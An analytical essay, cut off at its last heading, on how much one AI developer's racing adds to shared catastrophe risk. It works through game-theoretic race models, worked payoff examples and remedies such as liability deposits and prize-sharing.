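# How much one AI developer's racing adds to shared catastrophe risk

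## The question and the arithmetic behind it

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each wants to reach the next advance before the others. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think such models could cause a catastrophe, meaning a disaster that would harm every developer and the public, up to human extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the developer Anthropic, includes loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers, and adds that a commercial race can make them more acute.

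Each company sets its own pace, but the risk falls on everyone. Whether racing is rational for a company depends on how much its own speed adds to the total probability of catastrophe and how much of the loss it counts as its own, compared with what it gains by winning.

Economists call a harm of this sort a public bad. Nobody can buy a way out of it, and one person's suffering from it does not reduce anyone else's. Its opposite is a public good, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define as something that no one can keep others from enjoying and that one party's enjoyment does not use up. A stable climate is a public good, but ocean fish stocks are not, since a fish that one boat lands is gone for the next. A low risk of AI catastrophe is also a public good. A developer that pays for safety work bears the whole cost, while rivals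 that paid nothing share the benefit, so Blomquist and colleagues warn that markets may supply too little safety.

Safety costs money, and in a race it also puts a competitor at a disadvantage. Polborn (2025) points out in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that one competitor's restraint lowers the risk for everyone but also lowers that competitor's own chance of winning.

### The developers and the race

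The frontier is the most capable AI that any developer has at a given time. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, September 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as four top companies in the United States. On September 29, those four companies, along with Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The journalist Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

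Racing means advancing capabilities faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose without rivals. A fast developer is not necessarily racing, because it might have moved just as fast without them. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so more for one use leaves less for the others. At what Gan treats as full speed, capability research gets half of the computing power and safety research gets 5 percent.

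Amodei's essay instead proposed pacing, which means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match, without stopping it. According to Martin, leaders of the other three companies agreed within a day, but none wanted to slow down without some assurance that its rivals would not take advantage. Martin likens their position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also describes executives and researchers who increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own.

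### Two reasons to disregard the risk

A developer may disregard the risk because it bears only part of the loss, or because it believes its own conduct barely changes the total risk.

A developer that bears only part of the loss creates an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one making the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that because many harms from AI fall on third parties, companies may have too little incentive to prevent them. A catastrophe would destroy the developer's business and could harm its owners and staff in other ways, but nearly all of the victims would have no stake in the company. Economic models often leave those victims out. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster permanently ends the profits of two competing firms and costs them nothing more. Fudenberg and Koh remark that pacing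 would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of society's losses as their own.

Gan's model quantifies the externality that developers impose on one another. It calculates how large a cut in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, would persuade developers to accept one more month of delay. In an illustrative calibration, three developers deciding jointly, and considering only their own companies, would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 percentage points. If each decides alone and there is no prize for speed, the required cut is 0.75 points, three times as large, because each developer ignores the damage its speed does to the other two companies. Competition for commercial leadership then raises the figure to 8.3 points. None of these figures includes the public's losses.

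The belief that one's own conduct hardly matters is about a different quantity, the marginal contribution, which is the total probability of catastrophe if a developer races minus the total if it does not. In an extreme case of Polborn's model, it is zero. Each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology, and a catastrophe follows if the loosest choice exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance, so only the most reckless player affects the risk. Suppose one of two players has dropped all restraint. If the other halves the strength of its own technology for safety, its chance of winning falls from one half to one third in the simplest version of the contest, but the probability of catastrophe does not change. Restraint gains this player nothing, even if it fears the catastrophe far more than it values the prize.

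A small marginal contribution and an externality can each exist without the other. A developer with no rivals causes all of the risk, so its marginal contribution is as large as it can be, and it can't argue that someone else would have built the same thing. Yet it stands to lose only a company, while eight billion people stand to lose their lives. A developer that counts every human life as its own loss has no externality, but if it faces Polborn's fully reckless rival, its restraint would save nobody. Making developers liable for the public's losses could change the first developer's decision but not the second's, which only a constraint on the rival could change.

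A small marginal contribution also explains how a company can race toward something it expects to turn out badly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, once the market has more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

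### When racing pays

A simple payoff makes the comparison exact. Let a developer's expected payoff be its chance of winning (and surviving to enjoy it) times the value of winning, minus the total chance of catastrophe times its private loss. Polborn's players have a payoff of this form. Racing raises both chances, and it pays when

gain in the chance of winning × value of winning > marginal contribution × private loss.

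The comparison does not depend on the overall level of risk. For a given gain in the chance of winning, it is the same for a developer that puts the danger from its rivals at 1 percent as for one that puts it at 50 percent, because neither can remove that danger by holding back.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that racing adds 5 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning a $1 trillion prize. It also adds 0.5 points to the total risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy the company, itself worth $1 trillion. That valuation is at least the right order of magnitude, since Martin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. The expected gain from racing is 5 percent of $1 trillion, or $50 billion. This is ten times the expected private loss, which is 0.5 percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion.

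The developer would stop at the marginal contribution that makes the two sides equal:

break-even marginal contribution = gain in the chance of winning × value of winning ÷ private loss.

In the example, the break-even point is $50 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 5 percentage points, which is ten times the contribution assumed. Because the prize and the company are worth the same, the developer gains from racing as long as it adds more to the chance of winning than to the chance of catastrophe. A larger private loss lowers the threshold. If the people in charge valued what they would lose at $10 trillion, they would break even at 0.5 points.

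The social condition puts everyone's loss on the right-hand side:

gain in the chance of winning × value of winning > marginal contribution × everyone's loss.

If the catastrophe is human extinction, an extra 0.5 points of risk across 8 billion people comes to 40 million expected deaths. That figure is an average, since the added risk is a 1-in-200 chance that everyone dies. Subtracting the developer's own $5 billion loss leaves $45 billion of its gain, or $1,125 per expected death. Polborn, explaining how economists value small risks of dying, uses a round figure of $10 million per life. At that rate, the 40 million deaths are valued at $400 trillion, compared with a gain of $50 billion, and the break-even marginal contribution falls from 5 points to about 0.00006 points. A value derived from small individual risks may not carry over to extinction, and the calculation leaves out future generations,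 but the gap is far too wide to depend on the exact value used.

The left-hand side is open to more serious dispute. Much of the developer's $50 billion comes out of its rivals' expected winnings, since, as Gan stresses, some developer wins the prize however fast they all go. Society gains little from a change of winner alone, but it may gain a good deal from getting useful AI sooner. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A full social account would replace the prize with the value of getting AI sooner. If one developer's racing brought cures forward enough to save more than 40 million lives, the example would favour racing on social grounds too.

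### What the marginal contribution consists of

The 0.5 points in the example is a net figure, the sum of four effects.

- The frontier effect comes from dangerous capabilities arriving earlier, when safety research has had less time to prepare for them.
- The spillover effect comes from rivals copying the developer's methods or results.
- The response effect comes from rivals changing their own speed or safety work in reaction.
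- The replacement effect comes from a change in which developer leads, and so in how carefully the leader acts.

The response and replacement effects can be negative, so a small total can be the sum of large effects that partly offset each other. For example, a contribution of 0.5 points might consist of 0.5 from the frontier, 0.3 from spillovers and 0.1 from rivals' responses, less 0.4 because a more careful developer now leads.

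The size of the frontier effect depends on whether the developer is leading or trailing. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the risk depends on the more capable firm, so a trailing firm that speeds up adds no risk until it overtakes the leader. For a leader, the effect may compound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and works faster as a result, so reaching one capability early can bring the next one forward.

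Spillovers spread a developer's progress to its rivals, but they also weaken the motive to race. Gan argues that if every developer immediately published all its capability findings, nobody could get ahead and there would be no reward for speed. In practice, developers publish late and leave much out, so part of the reward remains.

One developer's racing can make its rivals speed up or slow down, so the response effect can be positive or negative. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that when one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down too, so racing speeds them up. In Gan's model, the direction depends on the size of the prize. When three developers start level and one shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it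 is worth less. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci describe another way the effect can be negative. Firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, so one developer's racing can make the others wait.

Gan's figures can be used to roughly separate a developer's own effect on risk from its rivals' response. In Gan's scenario, three developers race and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure chosen for illustration. If one of them slows to the pace that all three would have chosen jointly, the risk falls to 57 percent, so its marginal contribution is 18 points. Part of that fall occurs because its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. If they had stayed at 50 percent, Gan's formula would put the risk at about 61 percent. About 14 points therefore come from the developer's own frontier effect and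 about 4 from its rivals' response. Eighteen points is far above the 5-point threshold in the trillion-dollar example, but the developer also gains more from racing here, because it would lose almost all of its one-in-three chance at the prize if it slowed this much.

The model has no replacement effect because its developers are equally careful. Anthropic, however, has emphasized that effect. In remarks that Lawfare quotes, the company said that a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops capability work while its rivals have made no promise to stop, "would change who the front-runner is". It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The replacement effect is negative only if the developer that races is more careful than the one that would otherwise lead, and its racing determines which of them leads. Every developer,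 including Anthropic, has an interest in believing that it meets both conditions, but they cannot all be the most careful. If a developer does meet them and the effect is large enough, its marginal contribution is negative, meaning that its racing makes the catastrophe less likely.

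## One-shot race models: what an extra or faster competitor does to the total

In a one-shot race model, each competitor chooses once how careful to be, and chance then determines who wins and whether a catastrophe follows. These models can be worked through by hand, and they yield definite results about how an extra or faster competitor changes the total risk. The results conflict, partly because the models use different aggregation rules (ways of combining individual developers' risks into the total).

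### How individual risks combine

Suppose three developers each have a 5 percent chance of building a system that causes a catastrophe. If any one system can cause it and the three chances are independent, the world avoids catastrophe only if all three systems are safe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. With two developers it is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, so the third adds about 4.5 points. It adds slightly less than its own 5 percent because sometimes another developer would have caused a catastrophe anyway. The riskier the other developers are, the less the third adds. If the other two each had a 50 percent chance, it would add only 1.25 points.

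In Polborn's model, only the least restrained system matters, because if that one turns out to be safe, so do all the weaker ones. Three developers at 5 percent each therefore produce a total risk of 5 percent, which doesn't change if one of them leaves. A laggard adds nothing, and a leader adds only the difference between its own risk and that of the next most capable developer. The model assumes that one chance event determines the outcome for all developers, whereas independent risks would involve a separate event for each. Real developers use similar but not identical methods, so their risks probably fall somewhere between fully shared and independent.

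Another possibility, assumed in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is that only the winner's system matters. The total risk is then the average of the developers' individual risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning. If each developer's risk is 5 percent, the total is 5 percent with either two or three developers. If their risks differ, the total depends heavily on which developer leaves.

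The table compares the rules for three equal developers, then for three whose risks are 8, 5 and 2 percent. It assumes that the riskiest developer is the most capable, that all developers in the race are equally likely to win, and that none of them reacts when a competitor leaves.

| What can cause the catastrophe | Three at 5% | One leaves | 8%, 5% and 2% | The 2% developer leaves | The 8% developer leaves |
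|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any system | 14.3% | 9.75% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the most capable system | 5% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Only the winner's system | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.5% | 3.5% |

The developer with a 2 percent risk adds 1.7 percentage points to the total if any system can cause the catastrophe. It adds nothing if only the most capable system matters, and it lowers the total by 1.5 points if only the winner's system matters. A company's claim that its presence makes the race safer therefore depends on how the developers' risks combine, as well as on how careful the company is.

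In practice rivals do react, and in most race models their reactions account for much of the risk.

### A race that rewards skimping on safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a fixed capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60 percent chance of working and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

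A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

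Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and their enmity is 0.5. To overtake A, B must take fewer precautions, with a safety more than 0.3 lower than A's. If A chooses a safety of 0.6, B could win by going just below 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If B lets A win, it expects half of 0.6, which is also 0.3. B has nothing to gain from overtaking, so A wins with a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If A were any more careful, B would cut its own safety and win.

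The same reasoning works for any lead. B is indifferent between winning and losing when

A's safety − lead = (1 − enmity) × A's safety,

which gives

A's safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. A team that is far ahead can afford to be careful, and a team with a close rival cannot.

Without B, A would have no reason to skimp on safety, and the risk would be zero. B therefore adds 40 points to the risk even though it never builds anything. The whole contribution is a response effect, since it comes from how B's presence changes A's choice. In the table's simple arithmetic, by contrast, a competitor that was certain to lose would add nothing under the winner's-system rule.

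Enmity combines the value of winning and the private loss in one number. Compared with the outcome in which a rival wins safely, winning safely is worth e more to a team and a disaster is worth 1 − e less. At an enmity of 0.5 the two are equal. At 0.1, a disaster is nine times as bad for the team as victory is good, and at 1, it is no worse than losing the race. If µ is 1 and two teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk over all possible pairs is 67 percent at an enmity of 1, 42 percent at 0.5 and 10 percent at 0.1. The curves Armstrong and colleagues plot are all for enmities of 0.5 or 1, so they describe teams for which a disaster is at most as bad as victory is good. People who expected to die in the disaster would presumably consider it worse than that.

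Anything that narrows the gap between winning and losing has a similar effect. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) apply the model to firms that promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. Suppose A and B each pledge half of their winnings, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents of its own profit. Under the paper's formula, their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. A's safety then rises from 0.6 to 0.96, which cuts the risk from 40 percent to 4 percent. However, the firms would have to trust each other to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

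### When another competitor joins

The effect of an extra team is easiest to see when nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety, and each of n teams has a 1-in-n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, it gains some extra chance of winning, and this gain does not depend on how many rivals it has. The cost is that its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway, which happens only one time in n. So the more teams there are, the less often a team pays for its own recklessness. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

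safety = µ ÷ (enmity × n),

again up to a maximum of 1.

The next table, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, gives the risk of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A third team adds between 11 and 33 points, depending on what the teams know. More teams mean more risk, except that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks when they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the better of two. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

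Polborn reaches nearly the opposite conclusion: the second competitor creates the danger, but each further one reduces it. Polborn's formula gives a catastrophe risk of 6.7 percent with two players, 6.1 percent with three and 4.5 percent with five. These figures assume that players fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they value winning, that the risk rises in proportion to the power of the least restrained system, and that a system 10 percent more powerful than its only rival wins with odds of about 1.3 to 1. If the same 10 percent advantage gives odds of 17 to 1, the risks are 42, 39 and 32 percent.

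The models disagree largely because they combine individual risks into a total in different ways. In Polborn's model, a player who becomes more reckless than everyone else raises the risk whether or not that player wins. The added danger to the player's own life therefore does not shrink as the field grows, but the benefit does, because a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide a contest among many. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, at least when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the benefit stays the same as the field grows, and the added danger shrinks because a team's recklessness matters only if it wins.

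Polborn's figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium, and there is always another in which every player drops all restraint. The result also holds only if the newcomer is no keener to win than the existing players, because the keenest player sets the level of restraint for all. If a third player in the 6.7 percent example valued winning as much as it feared catastrophe, the risk would rise to 33 percent instead of falling to 6.1 percent. The two original players would match the newcomer's recklessness because they would gain nothing from restraint.

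In later work with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn finds that more competitors do make the race riskier. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

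Dziuda tells the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that firms shift towards speed because they are trying to outpace one another. If a firm with no rivals moves some money from speed to safety, it only has to wait longer for its prize, but a firm with nine rivals also gives them a better chance of taking the prize.

This shift explains the critical number of firms, above which they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Suppose winning safely is worth $1 trillion to a firm and a catastrophe would cost it $3 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the expected value of building AGI is 0.8 × $1 trillion − 0.2 × $3 trillion, or $200 billion. If more competition raises the chance to 30 percent, the expected value falls to −$200 billion, and the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it at the same level of risk, the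 firm faces an expected loss of $900 billion, so it is still $700 billion better off winning than losing. In this example the expected value reaches zero at a risk of 25 percent, so the critical number of firms is the number that pushes the risk to that level.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If the market has more firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI more dangerous. With only a few firms, however, it can make AGI safer, because the extra resources let them invest in both safety and speed. Limiting developers' access to computing power could therefore backfire if there are only a few of them.

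The result on market size is of limited use for judging a single company, mainly because it compares different ways of dividing a fixed pool of resources. A real entrant usually brings new money and computing power, and a company that leaves may release staff and chips to its rivals. The kind of competitor that joins also matters. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more cautious.

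### When one competitor gets faster

In the example of teams A and B, the effect of a faster competitor depends on whether it is leading or trailing. If B, which is trailing, improves its capability from 0.6 to 0.8, A's lead shrinks to 0.1. A's safety then drops from 0.6 to 0.2, and the risk doubles from 40 to 80 percent. If A improves instead, from 0.9 to 1.0, its lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 20 percent.

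This seems to favour leaders that pull away, but the model leaves out the main argument against pulling away, which is that more advanced AI may be harder to make safe. In the model, capability is harmless in itself, so a team with a capability of 1.0 can be exactly as safe as one with a capability of 0.1.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance determines their chances of winning, but better performance can also increase the computing power needed for safety. In the base case, each competitor has an independent chance of causing a disaster. The paper also considers a version in which only the winner can cause one.

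Whether cheaper computing power improves safety depends on how much harder it is to make a better system safe. Suppose that performance and the odds of avoiding a disaster each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If a 1 percent gain in performance lowers those odds by 1.5 percent, a competitor that doubles the computing power it uses for both performance and safety worsens its odds by 16 percent. If the same gain lowers the odds by only 0.5 percent, doubling both improves them by 19 percent. Cheaper computing power for everyone makes a disaster more likely when a 1 percent gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding one by more than 1 percent.

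When only one of two equal competitors gets cheaper computing power, the effect on disaster risk can reverse as the price falls. A moderate discount typically makes a disaster more likely, unless better systems are easy to make safe. A huge discount makes a disaster very unlikely, since the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about moderate advantages from extreme ones, so a developer cannot use the safety of an unbeatable lead to justify gaining a small one. They also note that a huge discount might not make a disaster unlikely if the developer wanted better AI for its own sake, because it would keep pushing performance after its rival had dropped out.

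Jensen and colleagues find that whether it is safer to speed up the more careful developer or its rival depends on the aggregation rule and on what "careful" means. Suppose that one developer believes safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, speeding up the worried developer is safer when the two disagree strongly enough, but it can be worse than speeding up the rival when they disagree only a little. If each can cause a disaster independently, even a large disagreement does not guarantee that speeding up the worried developer is safer.

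Surprisingly, when one developer is more careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it was better to help its less careful rival in many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tested. The developer with more to lose gives up less safety under pressure, so it can do without the help. All of these results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, not from general proofs, and Jensen and colleagues found exceptions to most of the simple rules they tried.

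### When one competitor holds back

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that all the firms can end up better off when one firm's credible commitment to a slower path makes its rivals slow down too. The commitment must be credible because the firm would be tempted to speed up again once its rivals had slowed. Bueno de Mesquita adds that the pressure to keep up may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm would relieve that pressure.

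Armstrong and colleagues do not model such promises, but we can work out their effect from the payoffs in the model. Suppose A publicly commits to a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.6. B can now overtake it with a safety of just under 0.5, which is better for B than the payoff of 0.4 it would get if A won. B is more careful than before, when its safety was 0.3, but less careful than A was at 0.6, so the risk rises from 40 to 50 percent.

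If A instead commits to complete safety, B can win with a safety of about 0.7, and the risk falls to 30 percent. So in this example the partial promise increases the risk and the complete one reduces it. In both cases B's response lowers the risk, but B replacing A as the winner raises it (the replacement effect). A would not make either promise voluntarily. Even complete safety reduces A's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.35, because A gives up the race.

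The jump in risk occurs because the highest score always wins. If luck also affected the result, a slightly more careful A would lose only some of its chance of winning.

### Luck and secrecy

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The competitors in their model are two states developing a military technology, not companies. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead counts. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and an 88 percent chance when it is 20. As decisiveness increases without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the original model.

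Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because the states have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety when a tiny lead settles the race. If the outcome depends mostly on luck, cutting corners adds little to their chance of winning, so they take good care. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and increases as the remaining steps become clear. If they are right, a developer's speed could matter most late in development.

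Luck also changes whether secrecy is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was lowest when no team knew any capabilities, even its own. They called this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true. Depending on enmity, teams may be safer knowing only their own capability or knowing everyone's. With two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. In the earlier table, where enmity is 1 and µ is 2, knowing both is riskier.

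Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this as a balance between two effects. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capabilities, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness about capabilities was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, so luck still plays a large role at the point where openness becomes more dangerous.

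The historical cases they give fit this pattern fairly well. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have calmed that race, but it intensified the race to launch a satellite. The United States learned from Sputnik's launch in 1957 that the Soviets had a working satellite when its own was nearly ready, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then sped up the American programme. These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety, however, since a state can build missiles or satellites faster without taking fewer precautions.

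Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can be dangerous. Real races often involve many tests, and a loser's tests can go wrong too. Suppose that neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, that enmity is 0.9, and that both states choose a safety of 0.8 when only the winner's precautions count. If the loser's precautions count equally, their formula implies that both states lower their safety to 0.44, which raises the risk from 20 to 56 percent. Precautions still reduce a state's chance of winning by as much as before, but they now do less to prevent a disaster if it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern when the states know one or both capabilities. A competitor that is likely to lose can therefore add risk in two ways, through its own system and by giving its rival less reason to be careful.

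### What a single round leaves out

Most of these models ignore when AGI arrives. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* is an exception, but in the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Polborn, a catastrophe next year counts the same as one in thirty years. A slower race in these four models also gives safety researchers no extra time, so the models cannot be used to value a month of delay.

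The competitors also get only one move, so they cannot stop after a near miss, match a rival's breakthrough or punish a broken promise. Firms can do these things in models where they react over time. Armstrong and colleagues describe their equilibrium as the end of a process in which each team trims its safety a little in response to the others. They calculate only where the process ends, not how long it takes or whether somebody could interrupt it. Jensen and colleagues do not let competitors enter or leave during the race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give each state a fixed capability. A laggard therefore never gives up and frees its resources for something else.

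The sizes of the effects are even less certain than their direction. Capability, safety and decisiveness are abstract quantities, and nobody knows how many units of capability separate one AI company from another. The percentages describe a model's behavior under chosen assumptions and aren't estimates of how likely a real catastrophe is. A single assumption can also change them drastically. Varying enmity alone moved the average risk for two teams from 10 to 67 percent, and Armstrong and colleagues offer no method for measuring enmity.

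## Timing models: when a shared loss deters and when it does not

Timing models let competitors choose when to act or how fast to go, so the models can show what a competitor gains or loses by waiting. Two recent models seem to disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe slows a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy a dangerous AI. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk can make profit-seeking firms hold back without government intervention. The models differ in what happens when one competitor waits.

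### A loss that cancels out

In Tan's model, two states race to deploy AGI, although the same reasoning would apply to two companies. The first to deploy wins the whole prize if its AGI is safe. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer the catastrophe.

For the player that deploys first,

expected payoff = chance of safety × value of AGI − chance of catastrophe × loss − cost.

For the player that lets its rival deploy first,

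expected payoff = − chance of catastrophe × loss.

To decide whether to go first, a player compares the two payoffs. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the player deploys when

value of AGI > cost ÷ chance of safety.

Suppose that deploying AGI costs $100 billion, the chance of safety is 80 percent, and a catastrophe would cost each player $3 trillion. A player then deploys as soon as AGI is worth more than $125 billion. If it is worth $500 billion, the player that deploys expects to lose $300 billion, but the player that waits expects to lose $600 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each player $30 trillion instead, the expected losses are $5.7 trillion and $6 trillion, so going first is still $300 billion better.

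The probability of catastrophe does affect the threshold, because a player wins no prize if its AGI is unsafe. If the chance of safety were 50 percent, the threshold would rise from $125 billion to $200 billion. The size of the loss cancels out, even if the players would lose different amounts, because each compares two outcomes for itself. Tan notes that the loss also cancels with more than two players.

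As in Polborn's extreme case, a player's marginal contribution to the risk is zero, so its private loss does not affect its choice.

### The suicide region

A player without a rival would deploy only if it expected to gain, which requires

value of AGI > (cost + chance of catastrophe × loss) ÷ chance of safety.

In the example, this threshold is $875 billion. Tan calls the range between it and the lower threshold of $125 billion the "suicide region". In this region, each player deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

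Doubling the loss to $6 trillion raises the upper threshold to $1,625 billion and leaves the lower one at $125 billion, so the suicide region widens. It widens because more of the deployments that players would have made anyway are now not worth the risk, not because players are more willing to deploy.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That may be slightly too strong even within the model, because a warning shot could convince the players that their systems are less likely to be safe, which would raise the lower threshold a little.

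Making the deployer liable for a catastrophe would change the payoffs. Because only the deployer pays the penalty, it does not cancel out of the decision to deploy as the shared loss does. Someone who cared about both players equally would count the loss twice and wait until AGI was worth $1,625 billion. Tan shows that a liability of twice each player's loss, or $6 trillion in the example, would make the players wait until that point too. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could put up that much, but a liability of $1 trillion would still raise the threshold for deploying from $125 billion to $375 billion.

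Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so Tan wants the money deposited before deployment. A player that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, whether or not a disaster followed. The deposit could then be much smaller than the formula suggests, because under the formula the player pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. Certain forfeiture of $1.2 trillion would deter as much as a 20 percent chance of paying $6 trillion.

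For companies, the bigger weakness is that doubling the loss accounts only for harm to the two competitors. A liability that also reflected harm to the public would have to be far larger.

The other remedy is to share the prize, as in the pledges that Bova and colleagues modelled. If the loser received 46 percent of the prize, the players in the example would wait until AGI was worth $1,625 billion, and the suicide region would disappear. An even split would remove the incentive to go first. A worse catastrophe requires a more even split.

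### What the cancellation requires

Waiting achieves nothing in Tan's comparison because the rival deploys an equally risky system at the same moment. The model also assumes that AGI becomes safer as the players spend more time on safety research, so the risk would fall if both waited. But a player deciding whether to wait doesn't count this benefit, because it assumes its rival will go ahead.

Let the risk depend on what the player does. It then deploys when

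chance of safety × value of AGI − cost > (risk if it deploys − risk if it waits) × loss.

This is the earlier condition for racing, with the cost of deploying added. The difference in brackets is the marginal contribution, and the loss drops out of the condition only if that difference is zero.

The table shows how much AGI must be worth for a player to deploy it, assuming the same cost and a 20 percent risk if the player goes first.

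| What happens if the player waits | Risk if it waits | Threshold for a $3 trillion loss | Threshold for a $6 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally careful rival deploys at once | 20% | $125 billion | $125 billion |
| The rival deploys later, after more safety work | 15% | $313 billion | $500 billion |
| Nobody deploys | 0% | $875 billion | $1,625 billion |
| A less careful rival deploys at once | 22% | $50 billion | Below zero |

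If waiting cuts the risk by even five percentage points, the threshold more than doubles, and a larger catastrophe now makes the player more cautious. The effect is strongest if nobody deploys. In Tan's description of a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first preserves the peace, so the prospect of a more destructive war deters it more.

In the last row, the effect reverses. A player that thinks its rival is less careful has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", and this reason grows stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. With a loss of $6 trillion, a gap of two percentage points is enough to make the player deploy an AGI that is worth nothing, just to keep the rival from deploying. If each player believes it is the careful one, fear of catastrophe makes both deploy sooner.

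### When only the careless player suffers

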